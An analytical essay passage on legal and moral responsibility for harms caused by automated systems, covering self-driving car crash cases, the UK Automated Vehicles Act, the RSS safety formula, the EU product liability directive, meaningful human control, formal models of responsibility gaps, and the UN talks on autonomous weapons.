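Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She had enough control to prevent the death, and she broke a rule she knew. Someone who watches television while driving an ordinary car is also to blame. But her inattention was predictable, because people who supervise a machine that is nearly always right stop watching it, just as the radiologists in the mammography experiment accepted its wrong suggestions. The NTSB calls this "automation complacency", and Uber had cameras that could have caught her inattention. The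 unfairness is less that she was punished than that nobody else had to answer in court for decisions that made the crash more likely.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

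In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving 67 per cent for McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts:

- $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate
- $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo
- $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating a victim

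That makes $242.6 million. The compensation covers only Tesla's third of the losses, so the jury valued them at about $129 million in total:

(19.5 + 23.1) ÷ 0.33 ≈ 129

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups urged the appeal judges to throw the verdict out, arguing it would oblige carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the judges to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation if the verdict survives. If that means three times Tesla's $42.6 million, the punitive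 damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

A split of 67 to 33 reflects shared control better than the outcome in Tempe, where one person took all the criminal blame. The split was possible because a jury can divide damages by percentage, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each defendant. But the verdict took more than six years, and jurors don't have to explain their figure, so a carmaker can't tell which change to its software would have reduced the 33 per cent to zero.

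### Who answers under Britain's Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) names the responsible party before a car goes on the road. A government minister must first authorise the vehicle and identify the features that can drive it safely and legally by themselves. A system that needs a person to keep watching doesn't qualify, so neither Uber's test car nor McGee's Tesla would have. The Act then creates three roles:

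- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the car drives.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take the controls but isn't driving because the feature is on. This person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.
- The licensed operator looks after vehicles that have no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis.

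CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide, explains that the minister can issue notices against these companies if they breach a requirement and someone suffers loss, or even "annoyance". Victims don't have to wait for a notice to be compensated. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays people hurt when a car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the 2018 Act is already in force.

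Three invented incidents show how the roles would work:

1. Aisha is answering emails on the motorway while her car drives itself, and it runs into a van. She has committed no driving offence. The insurer pays the van driver, and the self-driving entity has to answer to the regulator for the way the car drove. If the company gave false safety information to get its authorisation, that is a separate crime, with a heavier penalty if someone is seriously hurt.
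2. The car approaches roadworks and tells Aisha to take over. She ignores the warning, the time allowed runs out, and the car clips a barrier. Her immunity ended when the time ran out, so the law treats her as the driver again. The company may still be in trouble, because the car has to be able to cope safely when a user doesn't respond.
3. A driverless taxi stops in a fast lane at night. The operator's staff take 20 minutes to react, and a motorcyclist hits the taxi. The operator answers for the slow response. If the taxi stopped because its software classified a plastic bag as a rock, the self-driving entity answers for that.

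Aisha stays responsible throughout for things other than driving, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this scheme, including the immunity, is not yet in force. Since 15 May 2026 the government has been able to issue permits for automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The authorisation system and the rest of the Act are expected to come into force in the second half of 2027, according to a second CMS article, on how the government defines "safe". The standard is that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a consultation on ten draft principles for applying it closed in September 2026. Much will depend on those principles, because "careful and competent" is vague,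 as is the "reasonable military commander" standard.

The Act does offer some help in cases like McGee's. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes marketing rules that take effect on 7 January 2027. The rules are meant to stop companies from presenting driver assistance as self-driving, so that drivers keep paying attention in cars that still need a driver.

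### Blame by formula

The Act determines which company or person answers for a car. It doesn't determine which of two cars caused a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed to settle that with mathematics. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), translates the legal duty to take "reasonable care" into five rules:

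1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't move recklessly into another car's lane.
3. Even with the right of way, brake for someone who is already in your path.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formula partly because road testing can't practically show that a self-driving car is safe enough. People cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers think the public will demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Checking that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

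The first rule becomes a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

- d is the smallest safe gap. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
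- B is the most the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again. A car that always does so cannot hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. If two cars crash, at least one of them failed to respond properly, and whichever did is responsible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions between cars travelling in line.

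The proof depends on B, and nobody can know how hard an unfamiliar car will brake. The next table keeps the other values from the example and changes only B. It also estimates how many cars a lane could carry per hour, assuming that each car is 5 metres long:

| Assumed hardest braking by the front car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m | about 2,770 |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m | about 2,100 |
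| 10 m/s² | 34 m | about 1,830 |
| No limit | 54 m | about 1,210 |

Without a limit on assumed braking, every driver has to treat the car ahead as if it might stop dead, and the lane carries fewer than half as many cars as with a limit of 6 m/s². Traffic flows well at that limit, but many real cars can brake harder. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on the road where it hit Herzberg. Choosing the limit, B, is therefore a proportionality judgement about how much danger people should accept for shorter journeys. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set it, which would at least make a public body accountable for the choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly treats the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving as depending on what a particular society accepts.

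Under RSS, the car would probably have been responsible for Herzberg's death. Arizona law required her to give way, but under the third rule a car must still brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance. With the values above, a car at 45 mph needs about 54 metres to stop, and she was on the road when the car was 107 metres away. The formula doesn't determine whether Uber or Vasquez should be held responsible for the car, a question that Britain's Act settles. It also needs accurate information about where everyone is and how they are moving, which Uber's software never had.

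### Software makers under EU law from December 2026

A third approach leaves blame aside and makes it easier for injured people to get paid. The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by a day. Product liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The old directive dated from 1985, and lawyers had long argued over whether software counted as a product. The new one includes it expressly. The main changes for software makers are:

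- Software, including AI, is a product whether it comes inside a car or separately. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the car.
- A missing security update can be a defect, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract, as the law firm Reed Smith points out.
- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* also lists new presumptions that help claimants. For example, if a company refuses to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
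- Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The directive's disclosure rules could matter most in practice. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car has no access to its logs, just as the claimants in the SyRI case had no access to the risk model. Under the directive, a company that refused to disclose its logs would risk losing the case for that reason alone. Unlike in the Florida verdict, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a careless driver. If EU law had applied to a crash like McGee's and a court had found Autopilot defective, Tesla could have owed the victims their full losses, and would then have had to recover McGee's share from him.

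The law will, however, reach existing cars slowly. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules unless a later update or modification is substantial. The law covers harm such as injury and damaged property but not purely financial loss, so it would not compensate an Uber driver wrongly suspended by software or someone with a false benefit debt.

### When a clear rule blames the wrong person

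Settling fault beforehand doesn't guarantee that the right person takes the blame. The US regulation on pilots is clear and was in place long before Flight 447 crashed, yet Elish's moral crumple zone comes from this kind of rule.

RSS can produce a similar result. Suppose a regulator sets B at 8 m/s², and a driver brakes at 9 m/s² because a child runs into the road. The car behind keeps the required 29-metre gap and responds as the formula requires, but still hits the front car at about 12 mph. Under the model, the front driver is responsible for braking too hard, although most people would praise that driver. The regulator could avoid this by setting B higher, but then every car would need a longer gap and the road would carry less traffic.

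Elish notes that between 2015 and 2017 Google reported the accidents of its self-driving test cars and attributed nearly all of them to other people. A surprising number were rear-end collisions, in which the driver behind is usually considered at fault. Elish suggests that the cars may also have been slower or more cautious than local drivers expected, so that control over the accident was shared. This is only a possibility, since rear-end collisions are common in stop-and-go traffic anyway, but always blaming the rear driver would hide such a problem from the company that could fix it.

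The weak point in Britain's rules is the handover from the car to the driver. The driver's legal immunity ends a set time after the car's warning, and someone reading emails needs time to look up, understand the road and steer. If the set time is too short, the driver could be held responsible for a crash they had no chance to prevent. The government asked for evidence on handovers in its December 2025 consultation, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, so the time limit is still undecided. The government could measure how long distracted people take to drive safely again and set a limit that gives the slower ones enough time.

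Clear rules remain useful even if they sometimes misplace blame, because insurers can pay victims quickly and companies know what they must prevent. Misplaced blame does much more damage when it leads to a criminal record than when one insurer bills another. A sensible compromise is to let the rule decide who pays first, but have a court examine how much control a person had before punishing them. Engineers can also design cars that never hand control back to a person in an emergency. Google's team stopped working on cars that relied on this handover after deciding that it couldn't reasonably make it work.

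## Tests for whether anyone answers for a decision

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a named company must answer for a self-driving car, but this doesn't show that anyone there had enough control to deserve the blame. Designers can check for such control before a system goes into use. Philosophers in Delft devised a test of whether a system responds to the right reasons and whether anybody understands it. Logicians devised another for working out who could have stopped a decision and when.

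### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the debate on autonomous weapons in the 2010s. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that many people accepted the principle, but engineers had no definition to design to. They argued that having a person present isn't enough, because that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

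They start from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street, yet be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine and the people around it as a single way of deciding, and set two conditions:

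- Tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. If those reasons or the relevant facts changed, its behaviour would change too.
- Tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give good results without tracking the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A tester therefore has to change one relevant fact at a time and see whether the output changes.

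Tracing responsibility can lead back to an earlier moment or to another person. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

### Two invented tools

Suppose an army buys software that searches drone pictures for artillery and recommends strikes, which a duty officer approves. Testers show it a field gun and then an irrigation pump in the same spot, and it recommends a strike both times. They add a market beside the gun, and the recommendation stays the same because the software takes its population figures from a year-old map. The software fails the tracking test in two ways, since it responds neither to whether the target is military nor to who is nearby.

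It also fails tracing. The developers know about the pumps but assume the officer will look at the picture. The officer knows she will have to answer for the strike but believes the developers tested the software on farmland. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap, even though everyone acts in good faith, because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. CENTCOM staff and Palantir seem to have misunderstood each other about Maven in much the same way.

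Training the officer on the pump errors would fix the tracing, but the tracking needs better software and newer data, or a simpler environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't handle cyclists, and the army could restrict the software to a stretch of desert without farms or markets.

Suppose a city stops a tenant's housing benefit when her water meter has barely moved for two months, because she has probably left. The testers change one fact and put her in hospital. She still needs the flat, but the payments stop anyway, so this tool also fails tracking. It passes tracing, because the head of the benefits office approved it knowing that low water use can mean a hospital stay as well as a move, and expects to answer for the result. The family would know whom to blame, but the tool would still be bad. Writing to the tenant first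 wouldn't fix it, because she wouldn't be home to open the letter, but a phone call from a caseworker to her or a relative might.

A system can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still do something terrible. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't recognise civilians, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under such control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly guilty. So a designer has to check proportionality separately.

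The test also sets no threshold for passing, so two careful testers could disagree about the same tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave designers to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a later attempt to put the idea into practice, likewise treats how people and machines share control as too specific to each application for a general rule.

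### When the reasons don't settle the answer

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one answer. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that they often don't. A person choosing between careers in law and as a clarinettist may have good reasons for each, with neither the better choice. The two aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

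Tracing is also difficult when the reasons would support either option. If a program recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B in such a case, the doctor has to be able to explain the choice. She can say that A is younger, but that doesn't explain why A's age outweighed the reasons to choose B. Somebody may have built a preference for youth into the software, and the doctor can't defend a preference that nobody has told her about.

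The officers' widely differing limits for the same headquarters suggest that proportionality in attack has the same problem. Kozlovski says software could detect such cases and pass them to a person, but notes that this could make a system nearly useless if they are common. Designers can also add a rule to break the deadlock. That seems acceptable if they publish the rule under the name of whoever chose it, because the doctor or officer can then explain the recommendation and object to the rule.

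### Three officials and a vote

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study decisions to which several people or machines contribute in a fixed order. Each acts once and knows what the earlier ones did. They use three definitions:

- A participant is counterfactually responsible for a harmful outcome if, when their turn came, they had a choice that would have prevented it whatever the later participants did.
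- A responsibility gap occurs when nobody is responsible for the harm in this sense.
- Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more participants are.

In symbols, participant i out of n is responsible if this is true:

R_i = ¬γ ∧ ∃v_i ∀v_(i+1) … ∀v_n γ

Here γ means that the outcome is acceptable, so ¬γ means that the harm happened, and v_i is participant i's choice. The rest of the formula means that participant i had some choice (∃) that would have kept the outcome acceptable for every choice (∀) by those who came after.

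Suppose three officials vote in turn on whether to stop a family's benefit, and two yes votes are enough to stop it. Stopping it would be a mistake, but all three vote yes.

1. If the first official had voted no, the other two could still have stopped the benefit.
2. If the second had voted no, the third could still have cast the deciding yes.
3. When the third official's turn came, there were already two yes votes, so the third vote made no difference.

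No official could have guaranteed that the family kept its benefit. There is a responsibility gap even though the vote was unanimous. One way to close it is to give the first official a veto. The table lists every order of votes with at least two yeses:

| Votes in order | Responsible under simple majority | Responsible if the first official has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody | First |
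| Yes, yes, no | Nobody | First |
| Yes, no, yes | Third | First and third |
| No, yes, yes | Second and third | Nobody, because the benefit continues |

With the veto, the first official can always prevent a cut-off by voting no, so at least one person is responsible for every wrongful cut-off. If all three officials had a veto, all three would be responsible for every wrongful cut-off, and each could blame the other two.

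A veto helps only if the harm comes from approval. Jiang and Naumov describe US states where a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses clemency to a prisoner who turns out to be innocent, nobody is responsible in the sense of having been able to guarantee clemency. The governor couldn't overrule the board, and the governor might have refused even if the board had agreed. A designer therefore has to know which mistake matters more before assigning vetoes.

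Closing the gap for both outcomes is much more restrictive. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows the earlier moves has no gap only if, however it unfolds, one person at some point has the power to settle the matter either way, which they call an "elected dictatorship". In one example, a university dean can decide a question or hand it to a committee that votes by secret ballot. The dean stays responsible for whatever the committee does because the dean could have guaranteed the result, while no committee member can. By the same reasoning, an official who could decide a case but passes it to software stays responsible for the outcome.

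Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a procedure in which people act in turn can completely prevent diffusion of responsibility only if it is an elected dictatorship, where the group chooses one person to decide alone. They also prove that with two people, one of them must hold all the power from the start. Some diffusion is probably worth accepting, since the alternative is to remove checks that catch mistakes.

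If the third voter is a program and the votes are yes, no, yes, the only responsible participant would be the program, which can't answer for anything. Jiang and Naumov suggest that owners and manufacturers should probably bear responsibility for what artificial agents do. A designer who uses this test would have to name the person who answers for the program's vote, or no one would answer for the decision.

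### Responsibility for the gap itself

If nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for that gap in responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility. In the unanimous vote, the first official could have prevented the gap by voting no. The family would then have either kept its benefit or lost it through yes votes from the second and third officials, who would both have been responsible. The second official could also have prevented the gap by voting no, which would have left the decision to the third. So the first two officials are second-order responsible, and the third isn't.

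In one example, a reviewer who fails to review a conference paper is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair was ill and nobody had named a replacement, nobody is second-order responsible either. Jiang and Naumov, who give this example, prove that when n participants act in order, someone is always responsible at some order up to n, as long as there was some way to avoid the harm.

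In the Minab case, if it was nobody's job to move the 2019 note into the main targeting database, second-order responsibility falls on whoever set up the two systems that way.

### Why checking for gaps is hard

Three officials can vote in only eight ways, so anyone can check their procedure by hand. Each further yes-or-no step doubles the number, and 30 steps give:

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

A computer can check every case in a short decision procedure, but a procedure with a hundred steps has too many. A short formula can describe even a very long procedure, so designers would like to check the formula without listing every case. Jiang and Naumov prove that this is hard in general. For every combination of choices that leads to harm, the program must find some participant who had a choice that would have prevented the harm under every combination of later choices. The problem with this "every,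 some, every" pattern is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem with the same pattern. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method can solve all such problems.

Higher-order gaps take more layers to check. Checking that someone is responsible at some order up to d takes 2d + 1 layers, so second-order responsibility needs five and third-order needs seven. Checking for diffusion takes only two, as does checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion. Surprisingly, this combined check is easier than checking for gaps alone.

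These results describe the worst case. A procedure with a simple rule, such as one person's veto, is easy to check however long it is. The results matter more for a long chain of programs and reviewers with many exceptions, and they give designers a reason to keep such chains short.

### What the model leaves out

The definition of responsibility sometimes gives an answer that few people would accept. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry crashed into his car from behind. Jiang and Naumov assume that the lorry was too heavy for its driver to stop in time. The uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on, so in their model he alone is responsible. Most people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely, but the model begins at the yellow light and leaves out that choice. The verdict therefore depends on which decisions the modeller includes.

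The basic definition also leaves out what the person knew. In Naumov and Tao's example, Bob has to draw one of two straws that look the same. He could have drawn the right one, but nobody would blame him for not knowing which it was. They therefore also require that the person knew how to prevent the outcome. Reviewers who could have rejected the Minab target but mistakenly believed it was a naval base would be responsible under the basic definition, but not once this condition is added. Neither answer is quite right if they could easily have discovered their mistake. A designer can represent this possibility by including "search for recent information about the site" among the reviewer's choices.

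The model also leaves out pressure, so an official who can vote no freely has the same choices as one who would lose their job for it. Human Services' chief counsel could have recommended an outside legal opinion on Robodebt, but the executives didn't want one.

The model holds someone responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm was avoided, so a person who could have cut the chance of harm from 90 per cent to 1 per cent isn't responsible. Under the model, people who acted together can also escape responsibility. Any two of the three officials could have saved the benefit by agreeing to vote no, though none could have done so alone. Some logicians would hold such groups responsible, which better fits the common intuition about a unanimous vote but lets each member blame the rest.

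The formal test and the Delft conditions work best together, because the formal test identifies who had the power to stop a decision and the tracing condition tests whether those people understood it.

### Writing the answers down

A test done once at a design meeting is easy to forget, so several researchers want its results in documents that outlive the meeting. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, add the search for responsibility gaps to the stage where engineers write down what a system must do. Their method is for software that uses generative AI, but it would also suit the water-meter tool. The engineers fill in a table that leads from the system's behaviour to a requirement:

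| System's behaviour | Human role | Gap | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops benefit after two months of low water use | Caseworker sees only "tenant absent" | Caseworker can't tell a hospital stay from a move | No payment stops until a caseworker has reached the tenant or a relative |

The entries here are invented, but the four steps follow Mao and colleagues. They compared the method with an established one in a user study, and experts rated the resulting documents higher on six of seven quality measures. Most of the participants were students, and no company had tried the method on a real project. The study is evidence that the table helps people write clearer requirements, but it doesn't show whether systems built from those requirements have fewer gaps.

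Other proposals are about what a system records while it runs. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, wants a record of every decision with six groups of fields:

- the data available at the time
- the rule or the version of the model that produced the result
- how the decision connected with other systems
- signs of how good the decision was
- whether a person overrode the system
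- the time, with protection against later changes

According to Solozobov's analysis, a program with fixed rules can fill in five of the six groups almost automatically. A machine-learning model can fill in far fewer, and AI agents that delegate tasks to each other can't fully fill in any. Suppose a payment scores 0.72 for fraud risk, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator with the full record can ask whether the score or the threshold was wrong.

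A decision can have a complete record and still be wrong. Robodebt used a fixed rule, a division sum, so most of the fields in its records would have been filled in. Solozobov concedes that the record can't show whether a reviewer thought about a case or just clicked through it. Mixing cases with known errors into reviewers' work, as airports do with baggage screeners, would help show which reviewers are paying attention.

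A third idea is a public register. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI agent should have an entry linking it to an identified person or company, with legal limits that software checks each time the agent acts and a way to withdraw its authority. This would help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. But a registered owner may understand nothing about the system, so the register would be more reliable for establishing liability than for tracing. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice as future work.

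Arkin's responsibility advisor went further than a register by making operators read the rules before signing, though it didn't test whether they understood them.

### Human control in the weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

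Support for new law on autonomous weapons has grown. Nine states wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2015. By December 2021, 40 were calling for new law to ban and restrict them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations that year. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument.

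Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In the joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots urged the conference to turn those elements into a treaty within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations.

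The conference that ended on 21 November gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker verb. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity.

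The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It mainly argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. A ban on unpredictable weapons closely fits the tracing condition, because nobody can understand the possible effects of a weapon that nobody can predict. The ban on targeting people needs a further reason, since a predictable weapon could meet both Delft conditions and still target soldiers. One reason is that a soldier's status can change within seconds, through surrender or injury, while a radar station's does not. Some opponents of these weapons, including the Holy See, also hold that a machine should never decide who dies, however accurate it is.

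The UN human rights office adds that unless states ban weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them. Supporters of a treaty also worry about delay, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

Russia and the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, attributes this to their wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. There are better arguments against binding rules. The law of war, including its rules on proportionality and precautions, already applies to autonomous weapons. A broad ban could also rule out uses that endanger few civilians, such as the air and naval combat that Zając describes, and it could lead to more deaths if Heller is right that machines will make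 fewer mistakes than soldiers.

These arguments are stronger against a total ban than against the ICRC's proposed mix of bans and restrictions, which would leave room for many of Zając's cases. The existing rules also give little guidance on how well a commander must understand a weapon before launching it, which is where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see the greatest difficulty. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law there, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over.

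Any instrument must also settle whether a person has to approve each attack. Some scholars, such as Peter Asaro, think so, while others think careful planning beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be close in time to the attack, but doubt that commanders can currently exercise it in advance. Strict limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate would make that easier, because a commander would have fewer possible effects to understand.

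If the consensus rule blocks a treaty again in 2028, states could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. A separate treaty would probably produce stricter rules sooner, but fewer of the countries that build the weapons would join. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the landmine treaty.
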